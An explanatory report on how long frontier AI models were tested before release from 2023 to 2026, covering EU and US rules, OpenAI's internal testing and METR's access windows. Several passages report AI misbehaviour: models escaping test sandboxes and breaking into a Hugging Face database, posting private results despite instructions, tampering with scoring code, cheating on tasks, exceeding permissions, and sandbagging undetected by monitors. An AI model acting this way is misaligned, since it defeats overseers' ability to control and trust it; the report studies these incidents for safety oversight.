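# How long frontier AI models were tested before release, 2023 to 2026

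## What a testing window is, and how long rules say it should be

Before a company releases a major AI model, its staff test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as writing working cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who supervise it. Outside organisations and government institutes sometimes test it too. A testing window is the period before release when a given tester could work on the model. Since 2023, developers and testers have published enough dates to reconstruct some of these windows, but for many launches nobody has disclosed a duration.

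Published figures for testing time don't all measure the same thing. OpenAI said it spent six months on safety work before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, which included changing the model as well as testing it. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reportedly had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic launched that model in February 2026. Because the second figure covers only one outside tester, the two don't show that testing time fell from six months to three days. A comparable figure for GPT-4 would be the time any single outside expert had with the model. OpenAI wrote in its system card (a developer's published document on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards) that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but it did not give the length of their access.

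The three-day figure comes from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a second-hand list of published access times. Miclchen compiled it with Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked the results, and asks readers to check the original documents for anything important.

### Between the end of training and launch

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and testing can start on these well before the final version exists. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) suggested testing for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals during training, and argued that a sufficiently worrying result should delay or pause the training run.

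The heavier testing starts once the developer has a near-final version of the model. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides this work into a capability assessment and a mitigations assessment. In the capability assessment, testers try to find the limits of what the model can do, ideally using a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. In the mitigations assessment, they check whether the safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring) withstand attempts to get round them. The developer has to build the safeguards before anyone can test them, so the mitigations assessment tends to fall close to the launch date, when the schedule has the least slack.

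Internal teams carry out both assessments, and outside organisations may support either. Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could replace the internal work, because a developer's own researchers know the model's design and have deeper access to it than an outsider gets through a programming interface. They also distinguished external researchers, who may explore the model freely or study one property of it, from auditors, who examine it in order to give a judgement, or part of one, on whether deploying it is safe. A week might be enough for a researcher to find something interesting but still leave an auditor with no basis for a judgement.

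The results help the developer decide whether to launch the model, add safeguards or hold it back. Adding safeguards changes the model, so some of the earlier test results no longer describe it.

A launch doesn't always happen on a single date. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give its Mythos model to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks before the model became more widely available. For a release like that, "before launch" can mean before the partners get the model or before the public does, and the difference matters for the American rules.

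### Counting the days

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, had one of the better-documented testing windows. According to miclchen's list, METR received its first checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI launched the model on 7 August. METR described the evaluation as taking three weeks, which fits the 22 days from first access to preliminary results. Counting to launch instead gives 28 days, so both "three weeks" and "four weeks" can be correct descriptions of the same test. The longer figure assumes that METR could still use the model in the final week, which the public record leaves unclear.

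Both of those figures are access periods, meaning the calendar time from a tester's first access until testing stopped, access stopped, or the model launched. Writers often don't say which end point they mean. Rounding also makes the figures less precise. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the outside evaluators' access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one week in the main text and less than a week in a footnote. UK AISI got that model seven days before launch, so either description is defensible.

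Working time is the number of days that testers actually spent on the model, and it is often shorter than the testing window. For Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the US government's testing centre CAISI had a one-week window that included at least two or three days of red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Testers can easily spend the rest of such a week connecting tools, fixing broken test code and reading transcripts. Working time also doesn't account for the number of testers. Three days of work by two specialists counts the same as three days by thirty, and public accounts seldom give enough detail to distinguish them. Charnock and colleagues had to assume constant staffing to treat a longer window as more expert hours.

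A developer can lengthen a tester's window by handing over an earlier checkpoint, but the tester is then studying a model that is less like the released one. Charnock and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of long windows, because a model may change so much in 20 business days that the findings no longer apply to what the developer deploys. If the developer waits and hands over the final version, the tester has very little time with it. Which is worse depends on what the developer changes between the two versions. Outside testers worked with a series of GPT-4o versions from early March to late June 2024, but OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, so only about two and a half months of that period came before release.

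The largest difference between testing windows is who does the testing. A developer's staff can work on a model from the first checkpoint to the last, with access to everything, while an external evaluator (an organisation outside the developer) can start only when the developer allows it. This is the main reason the GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 figures are not directly comparable.

### What the time is supposed to buy

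A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where a company has to show why a system is safe and can't just point to the absence of accidents. For an AI model, the claim might be that this version, with these safeguards, does not give ordinary users meaningful help in building a biological weapon. Test results are part of the evidence, and the argument has to explain why they support the claim. The simplest version is an inability argument, which says the model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing even when someone tries to get its best performance. This argument depends heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. If a model fails a test after three days of elicitation,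 it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right setup yet. More time helps distinguish between these explanations if the testers use it well.

### A floor in Europe

The idea of a required minimum testing period predates any of the figures now in circulation. Shevlane and colleagues wrote in 2023 that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum duration for testing frontier models before deployment, and that this could also cover the time given to outside researchers and auditors. The proposal is one sentence long and gives no figure. The paper's authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose release schedules such a rule would constrain. They also advised developers not to make firm promises to customers or investors about when a particular model would be deployed.

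The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gave a figure for the testing window in July 2025. The Code's safety chapter applies to companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models carry "systemic risk" under EU law, roughly the most advanced models on the market. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). In a statement at the head of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting said they wrote it assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it.

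Appendix 3.4 commits companies that sign the Code to giving their evaluation teams "time to competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse the model evaluations", as appropriate for the risk, the method and how new the method is. It gives the example of "a period of at least 20 business days" (four calendar weeks), which it describes as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

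The Code commits signatories to adequate time for evaluations and gives at least 20 business days as an illustration of what is usually adequate. Charnock and colleagues write at one point that the Code requires at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which seems stronger than the text. A signatory that spent 12 days re-running a familiar automated test could probably defend itself, but it would be much harder to defend giving an outside team three days to build a new biology test from scratch.

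Appendix 3.4 covers a developer's own evaluation teams, and Appendix 3.5 extends the same terms to independent external evaluators. The tests are part of the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before placing a model on the EU market. The signatory identifies and analyses the risks, then decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate, so some of the 20 days could be spent testing an earlier checkpoint. These requirements don't cover lighter tests during development, such as automated ones that run when training reaches a set point. The appendix also leaves open whether several evaluations can share one four-week period.

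The duty to bring in external evaluators has two exceptions. First, a signatory can skip external evaluation for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The model must raise no materially different risk scenario from a reference model already accepted as safe, score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks (negligible differences and harmless minor gains aside), and have no known differences in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. A minor update could meet these conditions, but a new flagship advertised as the company's most capable model yet would struggle to. Second, a signatory can proceed without external evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none who were qualified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

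The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is legally binding. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the incentive to sign as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will treat adherence to the Code as showing compliance with the Act, which spares signatories paperwork and uncertainty. Companies may also show compliance by other means. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to a model or ordering a recall, began a year later.

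GPT-5 came out five days after the rules took effect, and whether its testing met the European figure depends on when the testing window is taken to end. METR had 20 weekdays between first access and the day before launch, which exactly meets the figure, but 17 up to the day it delivered preliminary results. The drafters counted time for analysis as well as for running tests, so some of that last week might reasonably count if METR was still analysing then.

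AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations that Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, contains almost the same number. As miclchen quotes it, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" to complete the stages of an evaluation when the system is "substantially novel". This is narrower than the European wording because it covers new kinds of system, not routine updates. It is also slightly stronger, since "necessary" implies that a shorter evaluation would be incomplete, while "appropriate" means only that the longer one is suitable.

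The Code lists the tasks that need time but doesn't estimate how long each takes, which leaves the choice of 20 days, rather than 15 or 40, unexplained. The quoted sentence from AEF-1 likewise refers to stages without giving their length in days. Charnock and colleagues come closest to giving a reason. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tools and basic prompting, find the obvious problems, and lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run those that failed. Longer windows allow tests built for the particular model and enough repeat runs for sound statistics. They also note the drawbacks for the developer, which must provide staff to oversee the evaluation and may have to release the model later. The argument is plausible and explains why four weeks would be better than one, but not why the window should be exactly 20 days. Negotiators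 may have chosen 20 because it was a round number they could accept.

### A ceiling in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 directs several departments and agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework under which developers could give the federal government early access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days.

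A model is covered if it passes a threshold for advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process to set that threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency makes the determination after consulting other officials. Cyber capability is the order's only criterion, so a model with alarming virology skills but ordinary hacking skills would apparently not be covered. In Europe, signatories must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control and harmful manipulation as well as cyber offence.

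The executive order gives the government access to models for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The government also helps choose those partners, who get their own early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure. Three accounts of the order are less specific about when the 30 days fall. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes assessment and access before public release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) describes access "for 30 days before deployment", omitting "up to". The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) places the period before developers release the models "more broadly".

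The government gets access first, then trusted partners, then the public, and the 30 days apply only to the government stage. The order does not set the length of the partner stage. If that stage lasted six weeks, more than two months could pass between the government's first access and the public launch, and someone working only from launch dates would greatly overestimate the government's head start on the partners. The order is less clear about a developer that skips the partner stage and releases directly to the public.

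The 30-day window looks like a compromise. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, recounts that the White House was ready to sign that draft in late May and had invited AI executives to the ceremony, but abruptly postponed it. Morrison Foerster attributes the withdrawal to worries that the order could hurt American competitiveness. The signed text doesn't explain why 30 days was chosen or specify which tests the government could finish in that time.

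The American 30 days and the European 20 business days are nearly the same length, since any run of 30 days contains 20 to 22 weekdays, but the American figure is a maximum and the European one is a minimum. A developer that gave the US government two days would still be within "up to 30", whereas two days would fall far short of what the European drafters had in mind for most evaluations. By its own terms, the American order also cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or pre-release clearance, and WilmerHale notes that the government gets no veto and that developers keep control of their launch dates.

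The public cannot check whether the framework kept the 30 days. The agencies finished it by the deadline of 1 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, and the White House briefed selected companies later that month. An official confirmed its completion to CBS News but gave no details of the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). In September more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports their complaint that secrecy favours the biggest laboratories, since the briefings had largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models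 it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would directly affect UK AISI, whose testing depends on American companies handing over models before launch.

Under a later voluntary accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, the companies adopt internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for carrying it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to have an internal team, an external auditor and a process for internal controls by the end of 2026, then minimum internal standards and a board committee's review by 31 January 2027. None of these milestones sets a number of days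 for testing a model before release.

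## Developers' own records of internal testing

OpenAI has published dated accounts of its own testing for GPT-4, launched in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026. The company chose what to disclose, and outsiders have few ways to check it. The dates are still useful, partly because some of them conflict with the headline figures.

### GPT-4: six months, seven months or a day

The six-month figure for GPT-4 comes from OpenAI's launch material. On its launch page, OpenAI wrote that it had spent six months making the model "safer and more aligned", meaning closer to what its developers intend. The programmer Willison (2023) quotes the announcement of 14 March 2023, where OpenAI wrote that it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model, using lessons from adversarial testing and from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* gives the time from the end of training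 to public release as "more than 6 months".

The system card at the end of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) supports a longer count. OpenAI wrote there that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and that it had been working on the model and its deployment plan "since early August", a little over seven months before launch. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI gives six months for "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration", and adds in a footnote that some safety work, such as testing earlier checkpoints, began sooner. The version of this passage that readers quoted after the launch gave "eight months" and had no footnote. OpenAI apparently corrected the number later. Eight months before launch would be mid-July 2022, so the older figure may have included the tests on earlier checkpoints.

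OpenAI said it waited six months partly because of "acceleration risk", the danger that a release pushes rival companies to move faster and cut corners. It asked forecasters how different launch plans would affect this risk, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it. OpenAI launched without the further delay and did not explain why in the card. Because concern about competition affected the wait, it is hard to use the six months as an estimate of how long the tests needed.

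The model also changed during those months. When OpenAI said that GPT-4 had "finished training" in August, it presumably meant pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word. Fine-tuning with human feedback came afterwards and drew on ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The testers therefore did not have in August the model that the public got in March. OpenAI distinguished between GPT-4-early, a version trained to follow instructions with few safety measures, and GPT-4-launch, the version it released. The more than 50 outside experts worked with GPT-4-early, other early versions and precursors of GPT-4-launch.

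The GPT-4 system card gives one date for tests of GPT-4-launch, the released version. OpenAI's staff tested it adversarially on 10 March 2023, four days before release. They had already tested several similar versions, so one day would understate GPT-4's testing. The length of its internal testing ranges from one day to more than seven months, depending on how closely a tested version has to match the released one to count.

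OpenAI partly addressed this problem by building automated tests for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, which it could rerun on successive checkpoints to see whether a change had made the model worse. The expert work was harder to repeat. Specialists in weapons proliferation put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes shortened the research by several hours. Outside cybersecurity experts found that it could explain some software flaws but was poor at writing code to exploit them. The GPT-4 system card doesn't date either exercise, and readers can't tell how much the versions the experts tested differed from the final one.

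The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire resources without human help. Its staff connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They then tested it on parts of the task, such as sending a phishing message to a particular person, setting up another language model on a new server, and hiring a worker through the website TaskRabbit. The versions they tested were ineffective at the overall task.

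ARC could not fine-tune the model, although fine-tuning might have brought out abilities that prompting missed. It also never had the final version, GPT-4-launch. OpenAI wrote that this version could handle longer texts and solve problems better, and that both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited earlier versions. OpenAI said that ARC would need to test the final version, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reach a reliable judgement about it, but released the model without that judgement. A week with the final version and permission to fine-tune it might have helped a good deal, whereas extra months with the earlier versions would not have solved the problem.

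### Testing a model by putting it to work

A developer's employees can also use an unreleased model for their own work. This extends testing beyond formal evaluations, because real work is longer and more varied than test tasks and exposes failures that nobody had thought to test for.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes failures that some staff encountered after the company gave them access to a model designed to work on its own for long periods. Its existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed these failures. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to behave better on long tasks, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control. It then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can predict everything a model will do.

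According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the model was the one that OpenAI had credited about two months earlier with disproving a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI therefore had a working model at least two months before the safety disclosure, though it switched off access for part of that time. The blogger praised the company for taking the model offline but thought that the repairs might be shallow. Internal use can reveal an underlying problem, such as a model's tendency to get round its restrictions to finish a task. If the developer only patches individual incidents, that tendency may remain and become harder to catch. On that view, a longer internal period can be misleading, since the number of visible incidents falls while their cause remains.

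Internal use also creates risks. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* recounts that the long-running model got onto the internet and posted benchmark results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, despite an instruction to keep them private. A day after disclosing this, OpenAI announced a more serious incident. During a test of hacking ability, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data, including the answers to the test. Both models were running without their usual safeguards. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later, according to Fortune (2026).

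Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face incident to an aeroplane on a test flight falling on people who had never boarded it. Part of the risk comes from good testing practice, because testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and that version is also the most useful to a thief or a malicious employee. The longer the model stays internal, the longer the company has to guard that version.

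### GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model, and this limits how it may continue testing. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

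OpenAI first applied this rule to Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated Friday 7 August 2026, reports that OpenAI had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, based on evaluations "over the past few days" and expert assessments. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

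OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions whenever Astra worked as an agent, including during training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would expand testing before any release and slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

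Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for urgency: the early evidence about Astra, and the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that some of Astra's training and evaluations met the new standards, but a significant number of workloads stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. The pause seems to have stopped some of the tests along with the training, so the weeks after 7 August were not all testing time.

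OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) followed on 1 September. The company now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold, and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release "over the past several weeks". On 28 August it had restarted its large paused training run, but that run was for future versions of Astra, so the restart doesn't mark the start or end of testing on the version OpenAI was about to release.

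The extra weeks produced new evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in its training data. So OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it built a chain of attacks that took over a computer when its browser opened a web page. Within 25 days of its first warning, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out the capability to concluding that Astra had it.

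OpenAI also tested the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, the company set very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. On 1 September OpenAI said a new wave of adversarial testing was still in progress, and it released Astra two days later.

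OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, refers to new rounds of automated attacks on the safeguards but gives no length for any of the testing. It also reports that when testers told Astra to underperform on purpose in an evaluation, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing, and it left less incriminating material in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol had. OpenAI stressed that it had instructed the model to evade detection in these adversarial tests, and that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model could hide it. This doesn't affect Astra's Critical rating, which rests on attacks that worked.

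OpenAI gave the following lengths for its internal work on the two models:

| Model | Date | Length stated | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 to March 2023 | Six months (the card's own dates imply just over seven) | Early versions and precursors of the launch version |
| GPT-4 | 10 March 2023 | One day | Launch version |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early August 2026 | "The past few days" | A pre-release version |
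| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August to 1 September 2026 | "Several weeks" of delay, with no separate figure for testing | Pre-release; the published cyber results are for the less restricted access that approved defenders get |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | None in the safety overview | Released model |

There were 19 weekdays from the serious warning on 7 August to the day before release. OpenAI used them for security engineering and safeguards as well as for tests. Testing had begun before 7 August, on a date that OpenAI did not give in its posts, and the pause interrupted some of it afterwards. The 19 days are therefore better understood as the time between the warning and the launch than as the length of testing, and their closeness to the 20 business days in the European Code means little.

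OpenAI also launched the model in stages. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on 1 September that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI planned to extend these later through Daybreak Blue, its access scheme for defensive security work. The model's most dangerous abilities were therefore still not generally available after 3 September. Their early users were also testers, whose findings could still change who got access next.

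### GPT-6.1 Astra and the reviews between stages

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had singled out a similar ability for praise in the previous Astra. Good results for one version may not carry over to the next, even when both have the same name.

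OpenAI was dealing with another incident at the time. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news article, reports that on 20 September a research model in training used a misconfigured internet address system to get past its network isolation and gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, a safety pause that reduced testing time, as in August. Anyone counting the days between a model's first checkpoint and its launch would have to subtract such a halt, which is possible only because OpenAI disclosed it.

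OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it is released to outside customers. The company held GPT-6.1 Astra back under this approach. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sealed test environments. Once employees start using a model, they can connect it to the wider internet and to the company's messaging system, code and internal infrastructure. Sealing the model off then no longer works as the main protection, so OpenAI depends more on the model's own behaviour and on live monitoring. After an outside release, it also has to guard against misuse by customers. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed written safety documentation even earlier, before any large reinforcement learning run continues.

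A review before internal use addresses part of the problem that the long-running model exposed in July. If the only serious check comes before public release, employees may already have spent months giving an untested model access to important systems. With an earlier review, some testing happens before employees use the model, and their use then provides a different kind of evidence. This makes a single figure for "internal testing" less informative, because three months in a sealed environment would expose different faults from three months of daily use by staff. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI mentioned a blocking alignment check before internal use but did not say when the model passed it, so even for that launch outsiders cannot tell how much of the time went to each stage.

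Internal use is valuable partly because models can behave differently in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company cannot put a model in every possible situation, and describes combining fixed tests with observation of real use and with AI agents that search for bad behaviour. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to detect respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is closer to the reverse of one worry, that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in practice. Repeating the same tests for another month would give a developer a more precise score, but the developer could still be wrong about how often the model misbehaves in use.

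## Independent evaluators' reports of the access they were given

Most of the published dates for private evaluators' testing windows come from METR, which has often reported when it first received a model, when it handed over results and which checks it left unfinished. A few others are for tests by Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people supervising them, and SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster.

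### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

OpenAI launched the coding model GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max on 19 November 2025 (*Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max*). METR had received an early checkpoint on 4 November and later published an unusually detailed log of the days in between.

On 5 November METR gained access to the model's written reasoning and sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about how the company had trained the model and used it internally. METR received a second checkpoint on 7 November. OpenAI answered the most critical questions on 10 November, and on 11 November METR learned that the second checkpoint was the final one. On 12 November METR learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

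METR describes the evaluation as taking two weeks. It first had access ten days before its preliminary report and 15 days before launch. But METR collected all the results in its published report after the bug notice, except those it labels as coming from an early checkpoint. It therefore had about two days to get clean results for the preliminary report, and at most five more before launch for any later tests. Someone who knew only the dates of first access and launch could easily assume that METR tested the final model for two weeks.

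The earlier days still helped METR correct its main measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. METR's staff read failed attempts by an earlier checkpoint and found seven tasks that were broken or ambiguous. Leaving these out raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, although GPT-5's rose by the same proportion. METR also used an automated monitor to look for cheating in 385 attempts. It flagged 27, staff confirmed 14 of them, and counting those 14 as failures cut the estimate by about an hour. Both corrections were larger than the 25-minute difference between this model and GPT-5. They didn't change METR's conclusion that the new model was a low-risk improvement, but they show how much a score can depend on people having time to read transcripts.

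METR could not complete a like-for-like comparison between its own scaffold, the program that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and OpenAI's. It read 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and hoped to cover all its main tests in future. A longer window would probably have been enough for both. More days with the same access would not have helped METR assess whether the model could sabotage work inside OpenAI. METR left that question out because it thought a convincing answer might require much closer cooperation with the company.

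METR based some of its conclusions on statements from OpenAI that it assumed were true and did not verify. One was that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR waited five days for the most critical answers, half the time it had before sending its preliminary report.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The review also leaves less time for testing, because the evaluator needs a draft ready before launch. METR shared its draft on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five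 days before launch. For GPT-5 the gap was six days, based on the date Lucas Sato gave for the interim report when answering readers' questions online.

### METR's earlier windows

METR tested o1-mini and o1-preview, OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering, in 2024. According to miclchen, METR had o1-mini for 12 days, from 28 August, and o1-preview for six, from 3 September, and finished testing both on 9 September, three days before launch. METR found that neither model did better than the best public model it had already tested, but it could not confidently set an upper limit on what they could do, which an inability argument requires.

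OpenAI (2024) reported a longer period for the same launch, writing in the o1 system card that its red teamers had access to various versions from early August through mid-September, or about six weeks. That period covered the whole programme, in which many people and organisations looked for risks in fields from the natural sciences to attack planning. METR had o1-preview for six days, but someone who read only the system card might think that every tester had six weeks.

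METR had a similarly short time with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the model's system card that METR had access to an earlier checkpoint for seven days and ran "quick experiments" using a scaffold METR had tuned for o1. METR says it received the checkpoint a week before release.

OpenAI partly made up for the short window by sharing internal test results. METR's results seemed consistent with them, and METR thought that checking developers' results in this way was promising. Such a check takes less time than a full set of new measurements. It works less well if the developer has missed something or leaves a result out, and OpenAI shared only some of its results.

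Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same month, and miclchen quotes METR as saying that it did most of the reported work on that model "in a single week". METR published that report on 4 April, at least five weeks after launch, and doesn't say in the quoted sentence whether the week came before or after launch. The figure is therefore stronger evidence of how long METR worked than of how long its testing window was.

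### METR's statement about o3

OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April 2025, and METR published its preliminary findings the same day. As quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had evaluated the models "in a relatively short time" and had used only simple scaffolds. It expected more elicitation to bring out higher performance, and said that testing capabilities before deployment is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

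In the system card for the two models, OpenAI reports that METR's work lasted 15 days, while METR's report gives three weeks, a figure that The Decoder repeated. Fifteen working days are three calendar weeks, so both figures probably describe the same period. Alternatively, OpenAI may have counted calendar days, and METR may have included time for analysis and writing.

METR seems to have meant that its time with o3 was "relatively short" for the work involved, though some readers thought it meant that OpenAI had cut its time. *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, All Global News' reworded copy of the TechCrunch article, includes a clarification dated 27 April that METR had not meant it had less time than for o1. On either count, METR also had at least twice as long with o3 as with o1-preview.

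According to OpenAI's summary of METR's report, o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts. In one task, which was to make a program run faster on a graphics chip, the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for instance by changing the timing code so that the program appeared implausibly fast. METR saw no sign in o3's outputs that it was hiding abilities on purpose, but such behaviour might not show up there. Reliable detection will probably require analysis of a model's internal reasoning, according to the summary.

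METR's two criticisms therefore need different remedies. With more time, METR could have built better scaffolds and probably obtained higher scores, but a longer window would not make pre-release testing sufficient. Part of the reason, as METR noted in its later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, is that some of the risks it studies, such as a model greatly speeding up AI research, can arise before public release. A test just before launch is too late for those risks, however long it lasts.

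The Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week for testing before a major launch. In response, OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. According to The Decoder, the company cited efficiency gains from automated testing and said that the checkpoints it gave testers were nearly identical to the final models.

The point about automation has some force for existing tests, which a developer can rerun quickly. METR's point about scaffolds still stands, because people have to design and debug them for each new kind of model. The point about checkpoints is harder to judge. OpenAI wrote in the o3 system card that outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but also that METR had evaluated "earlier checkpoints". METR may have received the final versions too late to use them. The bug in November showed that tests might need to be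 redone even when they were run on a checkpoint OpenAI considered final.

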